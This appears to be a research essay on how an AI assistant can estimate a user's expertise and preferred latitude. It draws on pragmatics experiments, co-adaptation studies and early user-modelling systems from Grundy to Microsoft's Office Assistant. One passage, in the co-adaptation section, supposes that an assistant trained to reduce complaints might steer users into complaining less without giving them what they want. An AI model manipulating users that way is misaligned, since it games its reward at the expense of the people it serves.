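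Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, had better evidence of what users felt, because the users themselves had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. Of 824 messages in English, 17.8% followed such a response. The best detector of dissatisfaction scored about 33% on a measure of precision where random guessing would score 17.8%. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then "5 more", which could suggest satisfaction, but the user had marked the ten as dissatisfying. In the Japanese data, a user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme but had not marked the response as dissatisfying. The dataset is small, but these cases show that an assistant can mistake dissatisfaction for satisfaction and the reverse.

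Missing corrections slow the learning down and can also keep the assistant on the wrong reading. Suppose it has mistaken the maintainer for someone who wants broad edits. It now overreaches on 70% of her requests, but she objects to only one in three and repairs the rest herself. If the assistant counts silence as approval, it sees complaints about 23% of its edits and concludes that she wants more than she says 77% of the time. That is just above the threshold, so it keeps making broad edits. The same can happen with the beginner. If the assistant reads him literally and recognises only 80% of his follow-ups as signs that he wanted more, it puts his p at 0.72 and stays literal. More data won't correct either estimate, since every new request has the same bias. The assistant would have to ask occasionally, or try the other reading when a mistake would be easy to undo.

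### What a per-user setting can capture

So far each user has had one value of p, but the same person may want different amounts of latitude for different tasks. Statisticians would split the variation in preferred latitude into four parts:

- **User:** some people want more latitude than others whatever the task.
- **Task:** some tasks call for more latitude whoever is asking.
- **User-by-task:** a particular person wants more or less latitude on a particular kind of task than those two averages would predict.
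- **Noise:** the same person wants different things on different days for the same kind of task.

A policy that is the same for every user can capture the task part by treating vague instructions differently from precise ones. Adding one setting per user also captures the user part. Capturing the user-by-task part requires a separate setting or estimate for each person on each kind of task, and no stored preference captures the noise.

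Suppose the structural engineer and the student each use the assistant equally for calculations and emails. The engineer wants more than she says on 30% of calculations and 90% of emails, and the student wants more than he says on 90% of calculations and 30% of emails. Each has an average p of 0.6, so a single setting per person would make the assistant literal for both, with an expected loss of 0.6, the same as under a uniform policy. Separate estimates for each person and task would reduce the loss to 0.3. The two people differ greatly, but only in the user-by-task part.

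Domain expertise is, largely by definition, a difference between users that varies by task. Tool experience and a general taste for control are more likely to stay the same across tasks. Measuring how much each kind of difference matters requires observing the same people on several tasks, and more than once on each, or noise will look like a stable preference. An assistant that keeps separate estimates for ten kinds of task also has far fewer corrections to learn from for each.

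### When user and assistant both adapt

The model also assumes that users keep writing the same way while the assistant learns about them, but people change their wording when they get bad results. Benyon and Murray's *Applying user modelling to human-computer interaction design* describes a problem called "hunting", which researchers had raised in the 1980s. The system changes to suit the user just when the user has adapted to how it worked before, so the user has to learn the system again.

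A numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the whole job the beginner wants is 1. His wording covers 0.2 and the assistant adds 0.2, so the result falls short by 0.6. He then spells out 0.6 more. If the assistant also adds 0.6 more, because it has noticed that he wants more than he says, they overshoot by 0.6. If both then cut back by 0.6, they are back where they started. Had only one of them changed, the gap would have closed at once. More generally, if the user corrects a share b of the gap each time and the assistant a share a, the gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b. They overshoot when the shares add up to more than 1, and at 2 they alternate indefinitely between too little and too much, with the gap never shrinking.

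Research on brain-computer interfaces, in which a decoder turns a person's neural activity into cursor movements, covers this problem in more depth. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that models of these systems can become unstable when the learning rates of the user and the algorithm don't match. Retraining the decoder completely every day disrupts the user's learning, but with occasional adjustments, people can develop much the same skill as with a fixed decoder.

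*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) proves that, under its assumptions, a decoder that adapts along with its user can't do better than the best fixed decoder once the user has learned it. This supports keeping an assistant's behaviour stable, though not necessarily the same for everyone, since the best fixed choice could differ from person to person. The approach could fail, according to Merel and colleagues, if designers don't know the user's objective or the limits on what the user can learn. Both conditions are likely with language, where, for example, a beginner can't learn to write "repair the loop" until he knows that the loop is broken.

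A machine that adapts to a person can leave that person better or worse off. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people move a mouse to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible, while a machine with a different objective also affected the bar's height. In one experiment with 20 people, faster adaptation by the machine led to better results for the human. In another, also with 20 people, the machine learned how they responded to its strategy and steered them to the outcome that best served its own objective, which left them worse off. An assistant trained to reduce complaints, for example, might steer its users into complaining less without giving them what they want.

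Even an assistant that adapts correctly disrupts users who had learned what to expect. *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption* proposes that a system should estimate this disruption and weigh it against the expected benefit before changing anything, and it fits such a model to experiments with 48 people using adaptive menus. In the two-user example, personalization stops being worthwhile when the assistant mistakes one user for the other 25% of the time. A disruption penalty of 0.1 per request would lower that threshold to about 17%.

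## Language experiments: what precise, technical or loose wording reveals

When a new user has no profile or files to consult, an assistant has only the wording of the request to tell a maintainer from a beginner. People face the same problem with strangers, and linguists have studied how they handle it. Listeners interpret the same words differently depending on the speaker, and they adjust quickly. But the listeners in these experiments could see or hear what kind of speaker they had, while an assistant might have to infer it from a line or two of text.

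### What a user leaves out

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed a "maxim of quantity", under which speakers in a cooperative exchange give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Listeners expect this, so they draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If a colleague reports that some of the tests passed, we conclude that others failed, because otherwise she would have written "all".

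A listener who hears "some of the results" can more safely conclude "not all" if the speaker has seen all of them. Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, had people read sentences containing "some". The context suggested either that the speaker should have known whether "all" was true or only that the speaker might have known. This difference immediately affected what readers inferred. Listeners can therefore infer more from an omission when the speaker knew enough to mention what was left out.

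The rational speech act model expresses Grice's idea in probabilities. It assumes that a speaker weighs how well each possible wording would convey her meaning against the cost of producing it, and usually picks a good one. The listener then works backwards from the words to the meaning. For an assistant reading a request, the calculation is

P(want | words, speaker) ∝ P(words | want, speaker) × P(want | speaker)

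The last term is the chance that this person wants a given thing, before the assistant has read the request. The middle term is the chance that they would use these words if they wanted it. The assistant multiplies the two for each thing the user might want, then scales the results to add up to 1 (hence ∝, "is proportional to"). Information about the user can affect either term.

Suppose a user asks for a script to import customer records and doesn't mention duplicates. Half of all users want the script to remove duplicates, and those who don't want this never bring it up. An expert who wants the step leaves it out of her request 10% of the time, because she knows that duplicates cause trouble. A novice who would want it leaves it out 70% of the time, because he hasn't thought of it. When the request doesn't mention duplicates, the chances that the user wants them removed are

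Expert: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

Novice: (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 41%

If the assistant can't tell which of the two it has, and they are equally common, the chance is 29%.

If overreach is three times as bad as an over-literal failure, as assumed earlier, the assistant should add the step only when the chance that the user wants it is above 75%. It should therefore leave the duplicates alone for both users, but it has much more reason to ask the novice. Reading his request literally carries an expected loss of 0.41, against 0.09 for the expert, so if asking a question carries a loss of 0.2, the assistant should ask only the novice. For a step that 90% of users wanted, the chances would be 47% for the expert and 86% for the novice, so the assistant should add it only for the novice.

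These figures assume that experts and novices want the step equally often. If 90% of experts want it but only half of novices do, an expert who doesn't mention it still has a 47% chance of wanting it, compared with 41% for a novice who doesn't mention it. An assistant that knows how experts write but not what they tend to want could therefore ask the wrong person.

The model also assumes that speakers are fairly economical with words. But Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016), in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, point out that people's natural descriptions often contain more or less information than a rational speaker would give. To draw conclusions from exact wording, a listener has to learn how far to trust each speaker's choice of words.

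### How listeners adjust to a speaker

People can learn this, at least with a fairly extreme speaker. The test uses an instruction such as "Pick up the tall cup", given to someone looking at a tall cup, a tall pitcher and two other objects. When the listener hears "tall", the instruction could still refer to either the cup or the pitcher. But if one of the other objects is a short cup, people look at the tall cup sooner, because a speaker needs the word "tall" mainly to distinguish one cup from another.

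Linguists disagreed about whether the form of the phrase triggers this automatically, whoever is speaking, or whether it depends on what the listener believes about the speaker. In *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, Grodner and Sedivy (2011) tracked the eye movements of 31 people following recorded instructions. Fifteen heard an ordinary speaker. The other sixteen heard one whom the experimenters made seem unreliable in several ways at once. They told participants that this speaker had an impairment causing language and social problems. The speaker also made occasional mistakes, such as calling a toothbrush a hairbrush, and used an adjective in 197 of the 234 descriptions that needed none.

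The short cup helped people find the tall one when the speaker was ordinary, but not when the speaker was unreliable. With the unreliable speaker, people stopped drawing the extra conclusion from "tall" but responded to its literal meaning just as quickly. However, for adjectives of size, the difference between the speakers was statistically reliable across participants but not across the objects used. The experiment also couldn't show which sign of unreliability mattered. *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* describes later work by Gardner and colleagues and by Ryskin and colleagues, who found that hearing a speaker misuse adjectives can produce the effect by itself, given enough exposure.

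An assistant might meet a similar problem with the word "just". "Just fix the indentation" usually rules out other changes, but it rules out very little when the user also writes "just build me a website" and "just plan my wedding". A word narrows a request only if the speaker would leave it out of a broader one. Grodner and Sedivy describe Sedivy's earlier experiment, in which the presence of a green banana helped people find "the yellow banana", but the presence of a green cup didn't help them find "the yellow cup". People rarely mention that a banana is yellow, so mentioning it suggests that there is a banana of another colour nearby, but they often mention a cup's colour for no particular reason.

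Listeners also remember what a speaker has called things. In an experiment by Metzing and Brennan, people were slower to look at an object when a speaker who had been using one name for it switched to another that fitted equally well. They seemed to expect a new name to mean a new object. There was no delay when a new speaker used the new name. By the same logic, if the maintainer has always written "format this" and today writes "clean this up", she may want something different today.

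Grodner and Sedivy's unreliable speaker was unusual, but ordinary speakers also differ in how they use words. In the online experiment in *I know what you’re probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen showed 80 participants 20 short clips each of an adult telling a child her chances of getting a blue or orange gumball from a machine. Each participant saw either a cautious speaker or a confident one. When 60% of the gumballs were the colour the child wanted, the cautious speaker said "You might get" one and the confident speaker said "You'll probably get" one. Afterwards, participants who had seen the cautious speaker expected "might" over a wider range of chances, and those who had seen the confident speaker expected "probably" over a wider range.

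In this experiment the cautious speaker had also said "might" more often, so participants could have learned only that the speaker favoured that word. Schuster and Degen therefore repeated it with both speakers using the two words equally often, and the difference remained. In a further experiment, 80 new participants heard each phrase and guessed which machine the speaker was looking at by distributing ten coins among nine machines. They guessed higher chances when a cautious speaker said "might" or "probably" than when a confident one did. In the model that best fitted the results, listeners learned both what each word meant to the speaker and which words the speaker preferred.

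A speaker's word preferences matter because listeners compare the words they hear with others the speaker might have used. Suppose two people both say "probably" for chances above 75% and could say "almost certainly" above 95%. One is comfortable using both phrases, so his "probably" suggests a chance between 75% and 95%. The other dislikes saying "almost certainly", so his "probably" could mean anything from 75% to 100%.

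The beginner who typed "clean up this function" resembles the second speaker. He doesn't know he could have asked for a repair to the loop, so leaving it out doesn't suggest he decided against it. The maintainer could have asked for the repair in a few words, so her not asking is fairly good evidence that she doesn't want it. This is a strong argument for reading the same words differently, provided the assistant knows which of the two it is helping.

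Participants in the gumball experiments could see the machine in every clip, so they always knew what the speaker was describing. An assistant sees the request but rarely learns exactly what the user wanted, and the corrections it gets are hard to interpret. Twenty clips were enough for Schuster and Degen's participants, but an assistant may learn much less from twenty requests.

Each participant also met only one speaker, so people could have been adapting to the experiment rather than to the person. *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* tested listeners with several speakers and found that they formed separate expectations about each one. *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* reanalysed data from that work and found that some listeners adapt more than others.

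### Round numbers and exact ones

Many requests contain numbers, and an assistant has to decide how strictly to take them. Someone who asks for a 500-word essay would probably be satisfied with 520 words, but someone who asks for 487 seems to want exactly that. How much leeway a user allows around a round number like 500 may depend on the person.

Beltrama and Schwarz (2024), in *(Im)precise personae*, showed 306 people cartoons in which a character looked at his phone and reported a price, distance or time as a round number. Participants then chose which of two phones he had looked at. One lay face down, and in the critical trials the other showed a number slightly different from the one he reported, such as $207 when he had said $200. Participants who chose the face-down phone were interpreting him strictly, since their choice implied that $207 wasn't close enough to $200.

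Half the participants saw a "Nerdy" character with glasses, school-uniform clothes and a serious face. The rest saw a "Chill" character, smiling and relaxed in casual clothes. Both characters gave the same answers, but participants interpreted them strictly 49% of the time when they came from the Nerdy character and 29% of the time when they came from the Chill one. The difference was largest among participants who didn't consider themselves nerdy.

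That comparison couldn't show whether the Nerdy character made people stricter or the Chill one made them more lenient. Beltrama and Schwarz (2024), in *Social stereotypes affect imprecision resolution across different tasks*, added a neutral speaker with no described personality, and found both effects when people chose a phone. In another task, participants saw the number on the phone and judged whether the speaker's statement was right or wrong. They were more lenient with the Chill speaker than with the neutral one, but no stricter with the Nerdy one. The speaker's gender made no difference in either task.

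Listeners therefore change their standard of precision because of a speaker's clothes or a short description of their character. But Beltrama and Schwarz measured only how people interpreted the speakers. There was no fact about what the Nerdy character meant, so nobody could show that the stricter reading was more accurate. An assistant that copied this habit perfectly could still misread studious people who prefer round numbers.

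People also infer what a speaker is like from how precisely they speak. In earlier work that Beltrama and Schwarz summarise, people judged speakers who used sharp numbers, such as 203, to be more intelligent and educated but also more pedantic than average. They judged those who said "approximately 200" to be friendlier and more laid-back. An assistant could go wrong by inferring a user's character from her wording and then using that inference to interpret her next request. For example, a user might ask for a 487-word abstract because a submission form specifies that length. The assistant might conclude that she is exacting, and then read her next request, for "a 10-minute talk", as a demand for exactly ten minutes.

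An assistant could avoid this by treating exact wording as evidence about the request, not the person. It could read 487 as exact and 500 as approximate for every user, without keeping profiles. Likewise, "no semantic changes" limits the task no matter who wrote it. Estimating expertise helps only with what the request leaves open, such as the unmentioned duplicates.

### How much expertise a message shows

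To adapt to a user's expertise, the assistant needs to recognise it from what she writes. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Siyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of expertise in 1,198 internal queries to an assistant for a customer data platform, 781 labelled "intermediate" and 417 labelled "expert". The researchers counted terms from the platform's official dictionary, measured sentence length and readability, and had a language model rate each query as a novice's (0), an intermediate's (1) or an expert's (2).

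| Measure (average) | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Official terms per query | 0.104 | 0.194 |
| Words per sentence | 9.66 | 11.0 |
| Readability (higher is easier) | 79.3 | 86.0 |
| Language model's rating, 0 to 2 | 0.431 | 0.528 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The experts used almost twice as many technical terms and wrote longer sentences. Their queries still scored as easier to read. Long sentences lower this readability score, so the experts must have used shorter words. Earlier research found that people associate long words with expertise, so an assistant that relied on that impression would have been wrong here.

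Siyan and colleagues conclude that these measures effectively distinguish the two groups. The averages do differ, but the measures look weak for judging one message at a time, as an assistant must. Technical terms show the clearest difference, yet experts averaged only 0.194 per query, so at least 80% of their queries contained none. If no query contained more than one, about 81 queries from each group had a term, because there were nearly twice as many intermediates. A query with a term was then as likely to come from an intermediate as from an expert. Guessing "expert" only when a term appears would be right for 65% of all queries, the same as always guessing "intermediate".

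The language model's ratings have a similar problem. If the experts' queries averaged 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 2, the model rated at most 26% of them as an expert's and at least 47% as a novice's. One reason may be that its instructions described novices as people who may ask vague or general questions. That description would make the maintainer a novice for writing "clean up this function".

A highly significant difference can still be of little use for classifying messages, because significance depends on the number of messages as well as the size of the difference. With 1,198 queries, a difference of only a fifth of a standard deviation would be significant at the 0.001 level. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, the curves would overlap almost completely. With equal numbers of experts and intermediates, the best cut-off would then sort only about 54% of messages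 correctly, against 50% for a coin toss. The real measures may do better, but a significance test alone can't show that.

In the earlier two-user example, the break-even error rate was 25%. Acting on a classifier that was wrong 46% of the time would raise the average loss per request from 0.6, the loss from reading everyone literally, to about 0.85.

If each message gave independent evidence of this strength, combining 25 messages would raise the accuracy to about 69%, and combining 100 would raise it to about 84%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because one person's messages about one task share much of their vocabulary. By the hundredth message, the assistant will probably also have seen some corrections, which are more direct evidence of how much latitude the user wants.

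Siyan and colleagues mention a more elaborate classifier by David and colleagues (2025), trained on users' self-reported expertise and their answers to assessment questions. Another, by Palta and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to sort Bing Chat users into five levels of perceived expertise. Siyan and colleagues adapted its instructions for their own ratings. The measured accuracy of such a classifier depends on what counts as the right answer. A classifier of perceived expertise could agree with its human judges every time and still overrate people who only sound knowledgeable.

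### When precise wording does not call for a literal reading

How an assistant should read a precise request depends on which part of the task the user has been precise about. "Normalise the whitespace, no semantic changes" specifies the change itself, so the assistant can do exactly what it says. "Checkout takes 840 milliseconds on mobile, get it under 300" is also exact and technical, but it specifies the goal and leaves the method almost entirely open. The assistant may have to change the database, the images or the order in which the page loads. An assistant therefore can't skip the estimate of expertise and assume that anyone who writes precisely wants it to do exactly what they wrote.

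Experts also leave things out because they expect the reader to know them. On many software teams, "bump the version" also means updating the list of changes. Leaving this unsaid follows the second half of Grice's maxim, which discourages saying more than necessary, and it can reverse the result of the duplicates example. Suppose half of all users want the list updated. An expert who wants this leaves it unsaid 80% of the time, while a novice following a tutorial copies out each step and leaves it unsaid only 40% of the time. If neither mentions it, there is a 44% chance that the expert wants it and a 29% chance that the novice does, so the expert's silence is weaker evidence that she doesn't want the extra step.

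An assistant would therefore need to know whether experts usually mention a step or take it for granted, and how much this expert expects of the assistant. Grodner and Sedivy cite research showing that experts adjust their descriptions to what the listener knows. An expert who has used an assistant for a year may rely on it to know her team's conventions, while one who started last week may spell out everything or wrongly assume that it knows them. How much of her domain knowledge she puts into an instruction therefore depends partly on her experience with the tool. The team's project files could be a more reliable guide than either her expertise or her experience with the tool, because they may state what "bump the version" includes.

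Users may also copy technical words from somebody else. When Siyan and colleagues had 13 users of the platform take a certification exam with the assistant's help, the novices often copied the wording of the questions, although the researchers had asked them not to. Their queries were almost twice as long as the experts' and contained more technical terms (1.97 on average against 1.22), and the language model rated them as more expert (0.670 against 0.439). An assistant relying on these signs of expertise would have given the novices the short, technical answers meant for experts. The group was small and the task unusual, but people often paste error messages, homework questions and their managers' emails into assistants.

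Another AI may have written the request. Suppose the beginner asks a chatbot to turn "clean up this function" into a better prompt, and it produces "Refactor this function for readability while preserving its existing behaviour." The new prompt reads as if an experienced programmer wrote it, but it rules out the repair he needs, because the existing behaviour includes the wrong totals. He may not know enough to notice. The wording is therefore poor evidence of his expertise, and even of what he wants. The assistant can mention the fault, but it shouldn't repair the loop without asking, because the maintainer could have written the same sentence and meant it.

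People writing in a second language can seem less expert than they are. A structural engineer who doesn't know the English word "deflection" might write that her beam "goes down too much in the middle", though she may have calculated deflections for thirty years. An assistant that took her for a novice would misjudge her and treat people differently because of their English. Auditors can test for this risk directly.

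Listeners seem to consider who is speaking when they interpret a hesitation. Speakers often hesitate before an uncommon word, and Discover magazine reports an experiment on whether listeners use an "uh" to predict what comes next. They learned to do so with a foreign-accented speaker who hesitated in the usual places. When such a speaker hesitated before common words, listeners never adjusted their predictions. Geertje van Bergen, one of the researchers, suggests that they took the speaker to have trouble naming even simple things, which would make the hesitation a poor clue to the next word.

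An assistant could likewise allow that a plain phrase may reflect the engineer's English and not her knowledge of beams. If her message also gives the span, the load and the type of section, that suggests she knows what a deflection calculation requires. But a novice could have copied those details from a drawing, so the assistant still can't tell from them how much it may change without asking her.

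## Early systems: stereotypes and expertise models from 1979 to 2014

A single message gives an assistant little evidence of a user's expertise. Designers faced the same problem when they first tried to adapt programs to individual users. Many of them had the program assume that a new user resembled a familiar type of person, then revise that assumption as it gathered more evidence. These programs recommended novels, answered questions about computer commands and helped people use office software.

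### How Grundy modelled a reader

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. It asked each new user for their name and a few single words describing themselves. In the paper's sample session, a user called John Greene typed words including "humorous", "friendly", "jewish" and "eccentric". Each word that Grundy recognised could trigger a stereotype, a set of traits that often go together. John's first name had already triggered a stereotype called MAN, and every user received ANY-PERSON, which supplied middling values for almost every trait.

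A stereotype gave each trait a value, usually from −5 to 5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. SPORTS-PERSON, for example, set the taste for thrills at 5 with a rating of 700, and the taste for romance at −5 with a rating of 500. Triggers had ratings too, because a clue could point to the wrong stereotype. Someone who didn't watch television triggered NON-TV-PERSON, which suggested that he was educated and serious. That trigger had a rating of only 800, since he might be unable to afford a set.

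When stereotypes disagreed about a numerical trait, Grundy took an average weighted by their ratings. Suppose one predicts a piety of −5 with a rating of 800, and another predicts 2 with a rating of 400. The combined value is

(−5 × 800 + 2 × 400) / (800 + 400) ≈ −2.7

Grundy lowered its confidence in the result to reflect the disagreement. It also stored the reasons for each conclusion so that it could find the faulty one later.

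Grundy chose a book by picking at random one trait that seemed distinctive of the user, gathering books that suited it, and comparing each with its whole model of the user. For John it picked liberal politics, inferred from the word "jewish", and suggested *Earth Angels*, a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. John said it didn't sound good. Grundy then asked about its reasons for the suggestion one by one, starting with the least certain. He had no objection to the character development, the romance or the politics, but he wasn't interested in the relationship of man to God. Grundy had inferred that interest from his mention of a religious group, and it replaced the guess with his answer. Two suggestions later, he agreed that *The Crying of Lot 49* sounded good.

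Users' answers also changed the stereotypes, which affected how Grundy treated later users. Each new stereotype value was a weighted average in which the old value counted a fixed number of times and the user's value counted once. With a weight of nine, an old value of 4 and a user's value of −2 would give (9 × 4 − 2) / 10 = 3.4. Ratings rose after a correct prediction and fell after a wrong one. Grundy couldn't determine whether a wrong prediction came from a mistaken stereotype, a mistaken trigger or an exceptional user, so it lowered the ratings of both the stereotype and the trigger. Over the trial, the MAN stereotype's values for suspense and fast plots fell. Rich had written it to describe American men in general, but the men who used Grundy were intellectuals.

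Rich's formula gave early inferences no priority over later ones, but they still had more influence because they determined which books Grundy suggested and which questions it asked next. An assistant that starts by interpreting a user's instructions too broadly could have the same problem, since it would mostly see how the user reacts to broad edits.

### What Grundy's test measured

Twenty-three people tried Grundy. When it used its model of the user, they said they might like 102 of its 141 book suggestions, or 72%. At the end of each session it suggested books at random, and they said they might like 54 of those 114 suggestions, or 47%.

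Better book choices may explain only part of this large difference. Grundy also used its model to decide which features of a book to mention, while in the random trials it picked those at random too. Users judged the books from these descriptions, so the tailored descriptions may account for some of the difference. Random choice is also a weak baseline. A librarian who knew nothing about a visitor would probably suggest something popular, and Rich didn't test a policy of recommending popular books to everyone. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the stereotypes from the effect of what Grundy learned during the session, such as John's answer about religion.

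One of Rich's examples shows how agreement between stereotypes can mislead. Grundy predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them were. The tenth fitted three stereotypes that predicted the interest (Scientist, Artist and Contemplative), but he told Rich he definitely wasn't interested. Stereotypes inferred from the same few words are not independent evidence. A success rate of nine out of ten is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the other users shared the interest.

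Grundy's users typed only single words and short answers, so it didn't use its model of them to interpret what they typed. Its success suggests that a few self-descriptions can improve a recommendation, but it provides little evidence about whether they would help a system interpret an instruction such as "clean up this function". *User Modeling* (Kobsa, 1993), a survey of the field, found that apart from Rich's test, researchers had done hardly anything during the 1980s to check whether user models were useful.

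### Levels of expertise in the UNIX Consultant

David Chin's KNOME modelled what people knew instead of what they liked. He built it in the 1980s for the UNIX Consultant, a program that answered questions in English about the UNIX operating system. KNOME used a "double stereotype", which sorted users by expertise and facts about UNIX by difficulty. The two together predicted how much a user would know:

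| User | Simple facts | Mundane facts | Complex facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A few | None | None |
| Beginner | Most | A few | None |
| Intermediate | All | Most | A few |
| Expert | All | All | Most |

One question could greatly change KNOME's estimate of a user's expertise. Suppose a user asks how to delete a file. She apparently doesn't know `rm`, a simple fact. Intermediates and experts know all the simple facts, so she must be a beginner or a novice, and probably a novice, since beginners know most of them. If she then shows that she understands something mundane, she can't be a novice, so she must be a beginner. From these two observations, KNOME could predict whether she knew hundreds of other facts.

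The UNIX Consultant used these predictions to decide what to explain and what to leave out. It also used them to choose between possible meanings of what a user had said, which is closer to interpretive latitude than anything Grundy did. For example, a novice who asks how to stop the printer probably wants to cancel a document, while an expert may want to shut down the print queue for everyone. If the program misjudges the user's expertise, it explains the wrong task.

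Drawing so many conclusions from one level is risky. An engineer who has spent twenty years on another operating system may not know `rm`, but she knows what deleting a file involves and why it can be dangerous. Under KNOME's table, she would be a beginner at best. Kobsa doubts that evidence supports a simple scale from beginner to expert, and cites a 1987 study of people's familiarity with operating system commands. In it, Sutcliffe and Old found that a model had to identify clusters of related knowledge, not levels. A single level would misdescribe someone who knows files well but knows nothing about networks.

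### TAILOR and the kind of explanation

Before the late 1980s, programs that adapted explanations to expertise mostly varied the amount of detail. In *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise*, Paris argues that experts and novices need different kinds of information. She compared descriptions of devices in books for different readers. Adult encyclopedias and a car manual for mechanics mostly listed an object's parts and their properties, while junior encyclopedias and a car manual for novices mostly explained how the object worked. In one such description of a telephone, the speaker's voice makes a disc vibrate, the disc squeezes grains of carbon together, and the current through them grows stronger.

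Some of the accounts for novices traced the process in great detail, so they weren't simply shorter than those for experts. Paris suggests that experts can work out from a list of parts how the parts act together, so explaining the process would waste their time. Novices can't work this out, even from a longer list.

Her program TAILOR, which described devices such as telephones, could mix the two approaches. For people between novice and expert, it used a list of the objects and basic concepts, such as electricity, that each person understood. In one example, the user understood loudspeakers but not microphones. TAILOR described the telephone by its parts because the user knew at least half of the important ones. It described the receiver simply as a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm. For the transmitter, it switched to explaining how sound waves make the diaphragm vibrate and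 the current vary.

Paris took the user's knowledge as given rather than inferring it, although TAILOR did add objects it had described to the list of those the user knew. She based her switching rules on published texts and calls them heuristics, to be replaced if psychological experiments showed something better. The rules are therefore not enough to determine how much an assistant should change for an expert. But her main point, that a single scale is too coarse, may also apply to an assistant's latitude, where a scale from "cautious" to "proactive" has the same problem.

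### Learning what a caller knows

TAILOR needed a list of what the user knew. In *Rules for the Implicit Acquisition of Knowledge About the User* (1987), Kass and Finin proposed ways to compile one from ordinary conversation. They studied about 100 calls to a Philadelphia radio show about personal finance, whose host knew nothing about the callers beforehand. From these they developed 18 rules, several based on Grice's idea that people in a conversation try to cooperate.

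One rule covers relevant information that people leave out. A caller with $2,250 to invest asked whether to take a fixed or a variable rate but didn't mention his other investments, which the host needed to know about. Under the rule, the caller either didn't know the information existed, didn't realise it was relevant or didn't know its value. He answered as soon as the host asked, so he evidently hadn't realised it was relevant. Another rule covers unnecessary information that people include. A retired woman described her pension and social security before asking how to take an annuity. The host needed only the lump sum and the monthly payment, so he could conclude that she didn't know how to make the decision.

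People's past actions are also evidence of what they know. A caller who says she has just "rolled over" two certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term savings, probably knows that they have a due date and that she can reinvest the money. If someone's choices differ from those the expert would have made, she may not know the expert's reasons. When one caller had $10,000 in stocks and $10,000 in savings, the host asked why she kept so much in savings, which paid poorly at the time. Kass and Finin infer from this that she didn't understand the low return. But she might have understood it and kept the savings because she wanted cash for something like a new roof.

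These rules produce specific facts about a person, which are more useful than an expertise level for deciding what an assistant should ask. The first rule is right about the beginner, who didn't mention the faulty loop and doesn't know about it. The maintainer didn't mention it either, but she does know about it. The rule works only if a knowledgeable person would mention everything relevant to her goal and the program has identified that goal.

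Kass and Finin admit that exceptions to their rules are sometimes easy to find, and they want the program to reach the conclusions a reasonable person would. They rejected a stricter version of the first rule, which assumed that cooperative people say so when they don't know something, because people are reluctant to show their ignorance and may avoid the subject. Kass and Finin had not yet built the rules into a working user-modelling system, so the calls illustrate the rules but don't show how often the rules would be right.

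### Adapting over the telephone

Later researchers tested adaptation in working systems. In *Flexible Guidance Generation using User Model in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Komatani, Ueno and colleagues separately estimated each user's skill with the system, knowledge of the domain and hastiness.

*Generation of Cooperative Responses using User Model in Spoken Dialogue System*, by Komatani, Ueno and colleagues, describes a phone system that told callers how many stops away a Kyoto city bus was. They used records of real calls to train decision trees, which classify a user through a series of simple tests. They note that speech contains clues that text lacks, such as whether callers interrupt and how long they take to respond. In tests, the adapted responses guided novices well without making calls longer for skilled users. The adaptation changed the guidance callers received, but not which bus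 the system looked up.

Kristiina Jokinen and Kari Kanto's 2004 user model for AthosMail, a voice email system, accounted for people becoming more skilled. One part of the model adjusted to the user's successes and difficulties during a session, and another followed her progress across sessions. AthosMail used both to choose among three levels of explicitness for its responses. A regular user who was having trouble one day could therefore get fuller guidance without the system treating her as a new user.

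Srinivasan Janarthanam and Oliver Lemon developed a system that learned when to use jargon. It helped people set up a home broadband connection and had to choose between saying "broadband filter" and describing the filter in plain words. If a user asked what one technical term meant, that was evidence about which others they might not know. Janarthanam and Lemon trained the system by trial and error on simulated users, then tested it on real ones. In their 2014 results, people completed 99.5% of the task with the learned method and 84.7% with a hand-written one, and conversations using the learned method took about 11% less time.

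This is some of the strongest evidence for adapting to expertise, because it measures whether people completed the task. But the system gave the instructions and the user carried them out. An AI assistant usually carries out the user's instructions, and knowing which words a user understands doesn't tell it which changes the user wants.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

In 1993, Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft began the Lumière project, which tried to infer what people wanted from what they were doing. It used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one thing depends on others. The program combined a user's recent actions, any help query she typed and a profile of her skills to estimate what she needed help with and how likely she was to want help at all. A prototype for Excel kept the profile between sessions and updated it as she completed tasks.

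Horvitz and his colleagues had first tested how well human experts could advise users by watching their screens from another room. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts didn't know what tasks the users had, so they were often unsure what the users were trying to do. Users took even bad advice seriously and began trying out features they didn't need. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly, and gave more advice of the same kind. A coding assistant could make the same mistake if it suggested an unnecessary change, saw the user working on it and concluded that she had wanted it.

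The project led to the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, best known for its animated paperclip. Horvitz and his colleagues reported in 1998 that the shipped version left out much of the prototype. It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate her competence. It considered only her most recent actions, and analysed these separately from the words she typed. Unlike Horvitz's later LookOut system, it did not weigh the likely benefit of offering help against the disruption of interrupting. Simple rules determined when the character appeared with a tip.

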